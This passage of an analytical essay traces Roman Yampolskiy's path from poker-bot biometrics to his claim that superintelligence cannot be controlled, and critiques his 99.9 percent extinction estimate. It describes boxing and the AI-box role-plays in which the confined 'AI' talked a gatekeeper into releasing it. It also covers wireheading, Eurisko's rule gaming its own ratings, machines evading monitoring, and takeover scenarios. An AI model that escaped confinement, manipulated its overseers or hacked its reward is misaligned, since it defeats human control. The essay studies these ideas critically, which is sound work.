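# Roman Yampolskiy's views on AI risk: from security research to near-certain doom

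## How did a biometrics researcher come to propose "AI safety engineering"?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who holds that people cannot keep control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 99.9 percent or more, and he wants a permanent ban on building such machines. He began his research on a much narrower problem, catching impostors at online poker. When he first wrote about AI safety, he called on engineers to build controls that he now thinks are impossible.

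A narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as folding proteins or sorting mail. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do the full range of mental tasks a human can, and a superintelligence is more capable than all humans in every domain. AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better version of itself, that version designs a better one, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and Yampolskiy largely takes it for granted in his early safety papers.

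### Recognizing a player by his play

Yampolskiy earned his doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2008. His thesis applied behavioral biometrics to intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that finds break-ins by watching for unusual activity. Behavioral biometrics identifies people by how they act, such as how they type or play a game, instead of by body features such as a fingerprint. It is cheap, needs no special hardware, and can run without the user noticing. A survey of the field that he published the same year, *Behavioural biometrics*, has 273 citations in the Scopus database. He also moved to Louisville in 2008, and he founded the Cybersecurity Lab there.

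If a thief logs in to someone else's casino account with the right password, only the way the thief plays poker can reveal the theft. Yampolskiy's *Human Computer Interaction Based Intrusion Detection* (2007) gives the example of a player named Bob. Over 224 hands, the software counts how often Bob folds (gives up the hand), calls (matches a bet), raises and so on, at each of four stages of betting. The resulting table of percentages is his signature. Bob is cautious before any shared cards are on the table, folding 67 percent of his hands, calling 21 percent and raising 4 percent. He is reckless in the 33 hands that get as far as the last card, where he bets everything he has 39 percent of the time.

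The software then builds the same table from recent play and calculates the Euclidean distance between the two. It subtracts each entry from its counterpart, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. A distance above a set threshold suggests that someone else is playing, and the network's administrator gets an alert.

To test this, Yampolskiy compared each of 30 stored signatures with a profile of the same player and a profile of a randomly chosen other player. The software got 78.33 percent of the 60 comparisons right, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. It accepted 8 of the 30 impostors and rejected 5 of the 30 rightful owners. Methods based on typing rhythm were much more accurate, at 94.7 to 100 percent in the studies that Yampolskiy reviewed alongside his own.

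He acknowledged that a signature can check a claimed identity but cannot pick one player out of a large crowd, because there are only so many ways to play poker. He also noted that people's habits change as they learn, and that anyone who obtained a profile might find it easy to fake, so he wanted the profiles encrypted. By 2009 Yampolskiy and his thesis supervisor, Venu Govindaraju, had software that continuously compared a player's signature with his current actions, as they reported in *Strategy-based behavioural biometrics*.

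### From players to bots

Yampolskiy recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds with Roman Yampolskiy* (2018) that online poker rooms at the time were "completely infested with bots", and that he ran a few himself. If a style of play could expose a human impostor, it might also identify a program. In *Behavioral biometrics for recognition and verification of game bots*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2007) tried the techniques used for humans on game bots and reported that they were feasible both for checking a bot's identity and for recognizing it.

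This grew into a small field that Yampolskiy named artimetrics, after "artilect", the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's word for an artificial intellect. In *Artimetrics*, Yampolskiy and Gavrilova define it as the study of how to identify, classify and authenticate robots, software and virtual reality agents. They had in mind military robots, museum guides and office assistants, as well as avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds. Police who want to know who is behind an avatar in the virtual world Second Life can ask the company that runs it. In a world with no central operator, they would have nobody to ask, and face recognition built for avatars might help. The security writer Bruce Schneier was lukewarm about the avatar work in *Facial Recognition of Avatars*, writing, "I suppose this sort of thing might be useful someday."

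Yampolskiy says the bots led him to think about superintelligence. He told UofL News' *Q&A* (2024) that they were "only going to get better", and he told the Future of Life Institute that he began to ask whether security could keep up with them. His writing with Govindaraju from 2007 partly supports this later account, since they were already discussing programs approaching human ability and intelligence, and the need to verify such programs. But nothing in the poker work shows how to control a bot once it has been recognized.

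Yampolskiy brought to AI safety a security engineer's habit of assuming that an opponent is looking for a vulnerability. He told the Future of Life Institute that most of his tools for thinking about intelligent systems came from security, and that many people who came to AI safety from philosophy, economics or political science lacked the tools to see it as a computer science problem.

### The case against machine ethics

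Yampolskiy first presented the proposal at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, he argued that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions, or to give them rights, were misguided. He called instead for "a new science of safety engineering" and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove their own safety even under recursive self-improvement.

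His university's UofL News says that Yampolskiy coined the term "AI safety" in 2011, and its article *Heading off catastrophe* adds the word "literally". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Roman V. Yampolskiy* also credits him with the term, and Closer To Truth's *Roman Yampolskiy* says he is "widely credited" with it. These sources are an employer's articles and short biographies. Wikipedia's article *AI safety* makes a narrower claim, that he introduced the term "AI safety engineering" at the 2011 conference. This claim is easy to defend, because he announced the name as new and others adopted it, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was using it three years later (MIRI, 2014). It is unclear whether anyone had written "AI safety" on its own before 2011, but such ordinary words are unlikely to have a single inventor. The concern itself was certainly older. *From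 Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, records that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI.

Yampolskiy also found his co-author for a longer version at that institute, which later became MIRI. Joshua Fox was a research associate there, and Yampolskiy was later a visiting fellow, according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in 2012, changes the goal a little, from the 2011 challenge of building machines that prove they are safe to building machines with "human-friendly values that they provably retain". This is much closer to how the Singularity Institute described the goal.

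Yampolskiy and Fox complained that researchers in machine ethics mostly argued over which school of human ethics to install, such as Kantian, utilitarian or one drawn from Jewish tradition. Philosophers had built these schools to answer the needs of human societies, and people do not agree on any one of them, so choosing one means imposing it on everybody else. The field also dealt almost entirely with machines of human intelligence or less, while Yampolskiy and Fox expected a machine that reached the human level to pass it soon afterwards. And a machine could know ethics perfectly well without being any safer. Passing a "Moral Turing Test" by correctly predicting how people will answer moral questions is evidence that a machine can predict people, but not evidence of how it will act.

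Rules do no better, in their view. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a famous example, tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. No list of rules covers every situation, and rules interact in ways that their writers did not foresee. Societies get by with laws that have the same flaws, but a more intelligent agent is better at finding the gaps than the people trying to close them, so simple constraints on its behavior "have no value".

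The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that law and trade would be enough, since it hardly matters what robots want if they respect property and deal by mutual agreement. Yampolskiy and Fox grant this for machines near the human level. They think it fails beyond that level because punishment and trade both need some balance of power. A machine that can evade monitoring can avoid punishment, and it has no reason to trade if it can get everything for itself.

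They saw no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to turn out good. High intelligence can go with almost any goal, and an agent that pursues a goal will normally protect it from change, much as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill. Giving the machine one nice-sounding goal is not enough either. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) uses the example of the order "make all people happy". Any human knows roughly what that means, but a machine looking for the easiest way to satisfy the words could lobotomize everyone, surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces, or kill them all so that no unhappy people remained.

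Yampolskiy and Fox offer no proof or experiment for their claim that no set of rules can cover every case. They appeal to a "general consensus" and cite an earlier paper of Yampolskiy's. The claim also counts against their own remedy, which is to build machines that maximize what humans value. They admit that human values are complex, inconsistent and different from one society to the next, so a complete statement of them looks at least as hard to write as a complete set of rules. They answer that a machine that shares our goals has no motive to look for loopholes. That is a real difference from a machine bound by rules, but it helps only if the goals are stated correctly, which they are not in the happiness example.

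### Confinement and the safe question

AI confinement, or "boxing", might control a superintelligence if rules do not. It means running an AI in an isolated environment so that it can affect the world only through approved channels. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested something like it in 1986, and the philosopher David Chalmers had recently written about keeping early AIs in simulated worlds until people understood how they behaved. Yampolskiy, who had earlier worked on keeping intruders out of poker games, contributed by stating confinement as a computer security problem. The AI must not exchange information with the outside through any channel, open or covert, unless the people in charge have authorized it.

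One version of his protocol allows only "safe questions". A question is safe if the possible answers are fixed in advance and a human could verify the answer without the AI's help. Yampolskiy and Fox give the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, which he thinks are about equally likely to work. Each will take three years to develop and test, and he asks the AI which to try first. If one of them works and the AI picks it, the cure arrives in three years. If the AI is wrong or lying, it arrives in six, as it would after an unlucky guess. The scientist devised both treatments himself, so neither can be a ruse by the AI, and the reply uses only one bit per option, leaving very little room for a hidden message. A panel of trained experts would vet every question beforehand.

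The example is neat, but it also shows the method's limits. The AI only suggests which of two things to try first, and the scientist already had both. Presumably a superintelligence's most valuable answers are ones people could not have found or checked by themselves, and the protocol rules those out. Chalmers had made a similar point about perfect isolation, calling it "impossible, or at least pointless".

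Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that any boxing strategy might fail against a superintelligence and "must be considered a stopgap measure". Vetting the questions would lower the risk while the AI was below human level but would guarantee nothing after that. Yampolskiy also reported Yudkowsky's role-playing trials, in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him in three games out of five. Five games between people provide little evidence about machines, but they do suggest that the human guard is a weak point. Yampolskiy compared confinement to prisons, which are worth having even though inmates sometimes escape. Confinement might provide "a little more time", and nobody had proved mathematically that it must fail.

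### The grand challenge

So a lasting solution had to lie in the machine's goals rather than in constraints on it. Yampolskiy and Fox defined the new field's "grand challenge" as developing a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human intervention. The AI would need safe and stable goals from the beginning. Ideally, each generation would also produce a proof, which outsiders could check, that it and any upgrade it planned were safe. In the meantime, they wanted review boards to restrict AGI research.

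This program is hopeful in assuming that the right kind of mathematics might exist and that someone could find it in time. Yampolskiy wrote in the same period that building a machine with a fundamental, lasting friendliness to humans seemed "very likely to work if implemented correctly", but he added that no one knew how to do it.

The doubts also appear in the 2012 papers. Yampolskiy and Fox report that de Garis and two AGI researchers, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, thought the challenge may have no solution, or none that anyone could prove correct. Yampolskiy and Fox also give their own reasons for worry. Errors multiply as a system grows more complex, and one bug is enough to void the guarantee. Even if the designers make no mistakes, a hardware fault or a short circuit could introduce a bug years later.

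Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasons within such a system may therefore be unable to certify a successor that reasons the same way, because it would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that this "may" make the safety proofs impossible. They were right to hedge, because a general limit on what a system can prove about itself does not rule out every narrower guarantee. They also thought engineers would have some help, since an AI that started out with the right goals would work to keep them and would guard them far more capably than any human could. In his own survey of the proposed solutions, Yampolskiy concluded that the search was "just beginning" and advised readers to keep in mind that the problem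 might have no solution.

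## What convinced him that superintelligence cannot be controlled?

In 2012 Yampolskiy still hoped that a well-made AI would help its engineers by guarding its own good goals, but within a year he was casting doubt on this. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, which he submitted in 2013, discusses "wireheading", in which a machine triggers its own reward signal instead of doing the work that should earn it. Something like this had already happened in Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules and gave credit to those that led to good results. One rule that emerged earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed them.

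Yampolskiy reviewed nine proposed remedies. He thought that hiding the reward function would probably work for early systems, but that a superintelligence would hack its way in or get someone else to do it. Many of the experts he cited believed that a sufficiently advanced machine would need no remedy, because it would foresee the consequences of changing itself and refuse, as Gandhi would refuse the pill. Yampolskiy replied that a real Gandhi would not know what the pill did. He argued that even if a machine predicted the effects of changing itself with 99 percent accuracy, one change in a hundred would be a mistake, and that a superintelligence, making trillions of decisions a second, "will go astray as soon as it is turned on".

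This calculation counts every decision as a decision by the machine to rewrite itself. A machine might make trillions of ordinary decisions without ever changing its goals, just as Gandhi can decline an unfamiliar pill. But Yampolskiy's later case rests on a requirement already present here, that the machine never make even one serious mistake. At this point he called wireheading an "unsolved problem" and did not call it unsolvable.

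### From "unsolved" to "impossible"

Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) wrote of the road to friendly AI that "All of the steps on the path are simply impossible." (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) Most of the reasons, such as inconsistent human values, bugs and hardware faults, had already appeared in the 2012 papers, but in those Yampolskiy had said only that the problem might have no solution. He was also more certain now that nobody could verify whether a self-improving machine smarter than people would keep to its values.

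He still looked for partial fixes. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed keeping an AGI's memory, speed and abilities at or below the human level, and perhaps giving it some human biases. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12, and a machine that could store it would have direct access to all human knowledge. They admitted that hardware limits would not be enough, and assumed that something else would stop the machine from buying computing power online.

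In Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), Yampolskiy said that he started working on control "with a lot of belief that it can be done". The work then turned out to be like a fractal. He would propose a solution, find ten new problems inside it by the end of the paper, and start again on those. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that he had first shown, one at a time, that the tools needed for control were impossible, and that it took him "almost a decade" to see what should have been common sense.

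A decade after his 2011 proposal would be around 2020, when he wrote his main paper on control. But by 2016 he had already published his conclusion that superintelligence cannot be controlled, and the only argument he cited for it then was about the limits of verification. His papers on prediction and control came later, so they look more like arguments for a conclusion he had already reached than the reasons he reached it.

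### One failure is enough

His training in security probably explains much of the change. Security engineers expect breaches. A company that loses money or data can fix the flaw afterward, so it aims for fewer successful attacks. A superintelligence that got out of control even once might leave nobody to fix the flaw. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker therefore wrote that the goal of AI safety is zero successful attacks, and they thought no defense could achieve it. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer."

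Their evidence is a history of picked locks, forged signatures and prison escapes, along with a list of 16 AI failures since 1959. Ten of the failures date from 2015 and 2016, which they call an exponential trend. One of those ten is a champion-level Go program losing a game. Products that used AI were also spreading and getting more press, so the increase may partly reflect more attention to AI.

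The "theorem" is a generalization from experience. Nothing could refute it, since a defender can always say that a system that has never failed will fail later. By 2020 Yampolskiy himself was calling it a "thesis". But he is right that a small risk adds up if it never goes away. If a safeguard has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent, and its chance of lasting forever is zero.

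The chance of eventual failure depends heavily on whether the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 98 percent. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a comparable law that would stop the risk from AI from shrinking.

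Yampolskiy expects the risk not to shrink because machines will keep improving while people will not. He says that culture, law and religion have never produced a reliably safe human being, but that a group can usually restrain one person because people have roughly equal power and intelligence. A machine "a million times smarter" would end that balance. This argument is serious, but it rests on an analogy and does not establish that control is impossible.

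### Predicting the moves and predicting the outcome

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
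3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

At most, this shows that no unaided person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Any particular decision could still be predictable, just as a weak chess player often knows that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. Tools can also help. Someone less clever than a program can learn what it will do by running a copy, although running a dangerous program may cause the harm that the prediction was meant to prevent.

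Safety also depends more on the outcome than on each move the machine makes, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they expected it to play to win, and it won. He quotes several writers who give this point more weight than he does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict roughly what kind of world it would create. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some futures, whatever the machine's goals. Yudkowsky and a colleague suggested that designers might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, without knowing its exact actions.

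Yampolskiy replies that there are many ways to reach any goal, and most of them have harmful side effects. Deep Blue's moves could do no damage beyond the board, but an AI acting in the world could do a great deal of damage while pursuing a goal that everyone had predicted and approved. He gave a practical version of this argument on The Great Simplification in 2026. The makers of a program that books flights can test it for foreseeable errors, such as a departure after the date when the traveler needs to arrive, but nobody can write such a list of tests for a system that invents new physics. This argument is better than the 2019 proof and does not depend on it. However, it shows only that testing will miss things, not that control must fail. Yampolskiy himself wrote in 2019 that although unpredictability rules out "100% safe AI", people can still aim for "Safer AI" because they can make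 some predictions about the systems they design.

### Safety or control

The next year, Yampolskiy made his broadest argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), asking how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He considered only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If engineers can control that, they can control the easier cases too. Cryptographers reason similarly when they design a cipher to withstand the strongest possible attacker.

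Showing that control fails in the worst case would not show that it fails in easier cases, and Yampolskiy left most of those to future work. He did say that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "fully controllable, explainable and safe". To apply his result to AI in general, he must also predict that progress will eventually force people to face the worst case.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the nearest rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that a workout would do him good. Yampolskiy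 argues that none of the four can provide both safety and control with complete certainty.

Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Suppose someone gives a machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. So there is at least one order that no machine can follow. The logic is sound, but it has little to do with danger. Yampolskiy gives Apple's assistant Siri as an example of explicit control, and Siri cannot obey "Disobey!" either, yet nobody would call it out of control for that reason. Engineers can exclude orders that contradict themselves. His more practical objection is that a machine may follow an order literally, as in his "make all people happy" example.

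At the other extreme, under delegated control, people are by definition no longer in charge. Yampolskiy's main example is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people would not be us. He told Clearer Thinking that his wiser self might want wine and theater, "and I like beer and circus". He grants that losing control this way need not mean extinction, but he calls it unsafe because the improved humanity might come to value something dangerous, such as having no more children. He considers this likely but gives no evidence for it.

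This is a very demanding idea of control. One commenter in the forum thread *Is AI Alignment Impossible* thought that the kinds of control Yampolskiy describes could well be impossible, but that people might still build an AI that makes the future much better. A passenger taken somewhere better than he had planned has lost some control without necessarily being harmed.

Most people would presumably choose implicit or aligned control, but Yampolskiy spends the least time on these options. He calls them compromises between the extremes and says they guarantee neither safety nor control. In late 2022, von Wendt and Ellen summarized his paper on the forum LessWrong in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, and one reader accused Yampolskiy of "handwaving the rest" after dealing with two extreme cases. The reader was right, since two bad extremes do not make everything between them bad. Yampolskiy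 had given Clearer Thinking a better reason for doubt. A machine that consults its owner but knows far more than he does can easily talk him into whatever it prefers, so the owner's approval may mean very little. This is a real obstacle to control, but it also falls short of proving that control is impossible.

### Borrowed impossibility results

Linda Linsefors, who also commented on the summary, thought that it gave too much space to the weakest parts of the paper and too little to its survey of other fields. Yampolskiy collects results and remarks from 13 fields, including economics, physics and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He reasons that if control requires solving a subproblem that has no solution, then control has no solution either. He presents most of this material as direct quotations and warns that he is "forced to cherry-pick quotes". Some of the quotations state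 theorems, while others are opinions or maxims, such as the engineer's saying that "anything that can fail, will fail".

The theorems are sound, but they often prove less than he needs. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. So an AI cannot combine everyone's preferences perfectly, but countries still hold elections, which have the same limitation. The cybernetics researchers Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem covers only the best possible regulators, and people might manage with one that is good enough.

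Rice's theorem, from computer science, is more relevant. It shows that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavior. If being safe is such a behavior, no universal safety test can exist. But engineers do not have to test every possible program. They can design one that they can check, much as an architect can design a building whose strength is easy to calculate. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made this point, and Yampolskiy concedes that "Theoretically, AI safety researchers are correct".

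He answers with an estimate of who will build the first AGI. A large machine learning conference attracts about 10,000 people and a safety workshop there perhaps 100, so he infers that about 1 percent of researchers work on safety. If they are ten times as productive as the rest, they have roughly a 9 percent chance of getting there first. That leaves a 91 percent chance that humanity will face an "arbitrary" AI. His argument now rests on a guess from attendance figures rather than on what is mathematically possible, and the estimate would change if more developers took safety seriously. Ignoring safety research also doesn't make a program arbitrary in the sense of Rice's theorem, since its makers may still have built something that others can check.

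Later work supports a weaker version of his claim. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that although no general method can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, engineers can still build AIs that are provably aligned. It proposes building systems that always finish their computations, which makes it possible to determine whether they are aligned but does not guarantee that they are.

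Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews newer theorems that deal directly with AI. One concerns checking an alignment property against every possible input. This is NP-hard for a simple kind of neural network, so the work is likely to grow explosively with the size of the network. For systems that can run any computation, no method can always give the right answer. Großmann agrees with Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee alignment in general under open-ended conditions, but stresses that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

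### What "impossible" means

The strongest warnings against declaring the problem impossible appear in Yampolskiy's own paper. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that people sometimes use "impossible" to mean that they have a mathematical proof based on stated assumptions, and sometimes to mean "I can't see any way to do that." The claim that friendly AI is impossible in theory covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy calls this caution correct and says he is aiming for the mathematical sense. His prediction proof, his paradox and the theorems he borrows are impossibility results in that sense, but each covers much less than control as a whole. Most of the steps connecting them to his conclusion are of the "I can't see any way" kind.

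He also quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that clearly stated algorithmic problems are usually either solved or proved impossible within about ten years. Early failures are therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard. This counts against treating the fractal of new problems as proof, though someone who has watched it grow for a decade may reasonably become more pessimistic. Christiano adds that a real proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

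The journal version of the paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), still holds that the control problem is not solvable and that "the best we can hope for is safer AI". Yampolskiy says safer AI is not enough, because where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet in his conclusions, as von Wendt and Ellen summarize them, he calls for more safety research because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". The two statements are compatible if extinction is all-or-nothing but effort makes it less likely. In that case, however, "not 100 percent safe" could mean a risk of one in a million or one in two, and the impossibility arguments do not establish which.

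In 2024 Yampolskiy published a book on these limits, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. "Unexplainable" refers to his claim that some of an advanced AI's decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and understandable to people. By 2026 he was more dismissive of opposing arguments, telling the podcast The Great Simplification that "there is no really counterargument so far" and that he knew of no proposed solution that could scale to superintelligence. He said some people tell him that everyone already knows no software is safe, and others that AI will help to make AI safe when the time comes.

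Yampolskiy is right that nobody has a working method. But researchers have published proposals, including one from 2024 called Guaranteed Safe AI. It would combine a model of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a program that checks the AI against both, with the aim of reaching a measurable level of safety rather than perfection. Großmann points out that such a guarantee would be only as good as the world model and the definition of safety, and doubts that anyone can model an open and changing world accurately enough. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that control is possible. That is reasonable to ask of a company that wants to build a superintelligence, but the company's lack of proof would not show that control is impossible.

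## What does his 99.9 percent mean, and is it justified?

People who worry about AI often express their concern as p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yampolskiy's is among the highest on record, and journalists have reported it to between one and six decimal places. His explanations of it in several interviews do not all describe the same probability.

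### Where the nines come from

In 2021 Yampolskiy told Clearer Thinking that a solution to the control problem was "very unlikely to be possible", but he gave no percentage. By April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put his estimate at 99.999999 percent, which leaves humanity one chance in a hundred million. The article quotes him calling Elon Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent "a bit too conservative", but does not quote him giving a figure of his own.

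The best-known version comes from his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman states the figure himself, introducing Yampolskiy as someone who puts it at "99.99 and many more nines percent". He then asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilization, and suggests a hundred years when Yampolskiy asks over what period. Yampolskiy answers with his analogy of the perpetual safety machine instead of a number. He says keeping control would mean writing the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more.

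He never states a p(doom) in the rest of the conversation, which lasts more than two hours. He says "99.9" once, about how reliable mathematical checks on software could become. He comes closest to certainty when Fridman asks whether we live in a simulation, answering that he knows never to say 100 percent but is "pretty close to that". Even so, Ana Altchek reported in Business Insider's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* that he had told Fridman the chance of doom was 99.9 percent within the next hundred years.

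Yampolskiy has not disowned these figures. Some time after he appeared on Joe Rogan's show, Geoff Nielson of the podcast Digital Disruption asked him whether 99.99 percent was missing a couple of nines, and he replied, "Keep adding nines." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still used 99.99 percent in September 2026. The individual nines do not measure anything. He told The Great Simplification that same month that the figure "just represents the impossibility" of building a superintelligence that people control. He said that if someone asked you for the odds of making a perpetual motion machine, you would say zero.

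If so, the difference between 99.9 and 99.999999 percent is not meaningful, even though the first figure, taken literally, gives humanity a 100,000 times higher chance of survival than the second.

### The chance if it is built, and the overall chance

In September 2026, Yampolskiy explained that if someone builds a general superintelligence, people will not control it, and then it is only "a question of time before it decides to do something with us". This leaves open whether anyone will build one. He had given Digital Disruption a different explanation earlier, when Nielson asked why his figure was not 100 percent. He said that his argument might contain a mistake, and that there was a "tiny chance" people would be smart enough to settle for less dangerous AI tools. The second reason makes sense only if the figure is the overall chance of doom, which depends on whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

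The overall chance is a product of three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(uncontrolled if built) × P(extinction if uncontrolled)

This leaves out people using weaker AI as a weapon, for example to design a virus. Yampolskiy worries about that too, but he thinks it might kill many people rather than everyone.

A product of probabilities cannot be larger than its smallest factor, so for the overall chance to be 99.9 percent, each of the three must be at least 99.9 percent. The chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence could then be at most one in a thousand, and the ban he wants would almost certainly fail. He sometimes sounds that pessimistic, as when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was "not for a second thinking" that anyone would heed his message. But in 2026 he saw "positive signs", including government bans on a few models and lab leaders who seemed open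 to a pause. If these signs matter, a chance of stopping below one in a thousand is hard to believe.

Suppose instead that the chance of a superintelligence being built is 0.9, the chance that people cannot control it is 0.999, and the chance that it then kills everyone is 0.9. The chance of extinction is then about 81 percent, even if he is right about almost everything he says about control. That would still be horrifying, but humanity would be about 190 times as likely to survive as it would be if the chance of extinction were 99.9 percent.

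### From lost control to extinction

His work gives the least support to the last of the three factors, although he granted in 2020 that losing control need not mean extinction. In interviews, he mostly fills this gap by arguing that a superintelligence would have no use for people. When Nielson asked whether it might leave humans alone, as humans mostly leave squirrels alone, Yampolskiy replied that it might, but that people would have no say. It could wipe out all life on Earth to keep its servers cool, or turn the planet into fuel for a trip to another galaxy. He told Fridman that merging with the machines would not help for long either, because people would become a "biological bottleneck" once they had nothing left to add.

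This argument is serious because a machine could kill everyone without hating anyone, as a side effect of rebuilding the planet for its own purposes. But Yampolskiy only offers examples of goals it might have, with no way to estimate how often a superintelligence would have such goals. He also told Fridman that when a technologically advanced civilization visited a more primitive one, the result was genocide "every single time". That is not true. Conquest has often been catastrophic, but many conquered peoples survived it.

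His own view of prediction also makes this certainty harder to justify. When Fridman asked how a superintelligence would kill everyone, Yampolskiy said nobody can predict what a smarter system will do. Squirrels plotting to kill humans would never think of the methods humans could. Deep Blue's developers could expect it to win because they knew it was trying to. If nobody knows what a superintelligence will be trying to do, it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.9 percent sure it will leave no survivors.

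Yampolskiy also worries about outcomes other than extinction, some of which he considers worse. In his 2020 paper, he noted that treating extinction as the worst case ignores "suffering risks", in which people live on in such misery that they wish they were dead. This could result from malice or a mistake, or because the machine had "scientific curiosity about pain", as he told The Great Simplification. If the machine could also stop people from aging, death would no longer end the torture. He also talks about "ikigai risk", named after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In this case, people are alive and perhaps comfortable, but they might live like animals in a zoo, with nothing to contribute because machines do everything better.

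These possibilities are good reasons not to build a superintelligence, but they cannot raise the chance of extinction, since people who are suffering or living in a zoo are still alive. Unless the machine kills them later, any probability given to such a future must be subtracted from that of extinction. If "doom" includes all of these futures, the last factor could well be close to 1, but then 99.9 percent is not the chance that AI "wipes us out", as the headlines put it. It is also debatable whether a loss of purpose counts as doom. Yampolskiy compared people without work to retirees, who can socialize or go fishing, and said, "I don't think we're going to be bored."

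Yampolskiy chooses his examples partly to persuade. When the host of The Great Simplification asked him how he could encourage caution without causing fear and paralysis, he said that fear and paralysis among the people developing superintelligence "is what we hope for", and that this was why he mentioned suffering risks.

### A hundred years, or eventually

The figure also depends on the period it covers. Fridman suggested a hundred years and Altchek reported the same period, but the question on The Great Simplification was about AI "eventually" causing extinction. If the risk were the same every year, a 99.9 percent chance of doom within a century would require a yearly risk of about 6.7 percent, because a 93.3 percent chance of avoiding doom each year leaves about a 0.1 percent chance of avoiding it for a hundred years. A yearly risk of 1 percent gives about 63 percent over a century and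 takes almost 700 years to reach 99.9 percent. So a fairly small yearly risk could justify 99.9 percent for "eventually" but fall far short of justifying it for the next hundred years.

Yampolskiy expects the risk to jump when superintelligence arrives rather than stay constant, which could make the chance of extinction within a century much higher. But he also told Digital Disruption that a superintelligence would be practically immortal and would have no reason to hurry. It might wait decades or centuries while people came to depend on it and it built its own factories and robots, so "maybe we have a hundred years of utopia". If there were even a 5 percent chance of a wait that long, the chance of extinction within a hundred years could be at most 95 percent.

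### Adding nines

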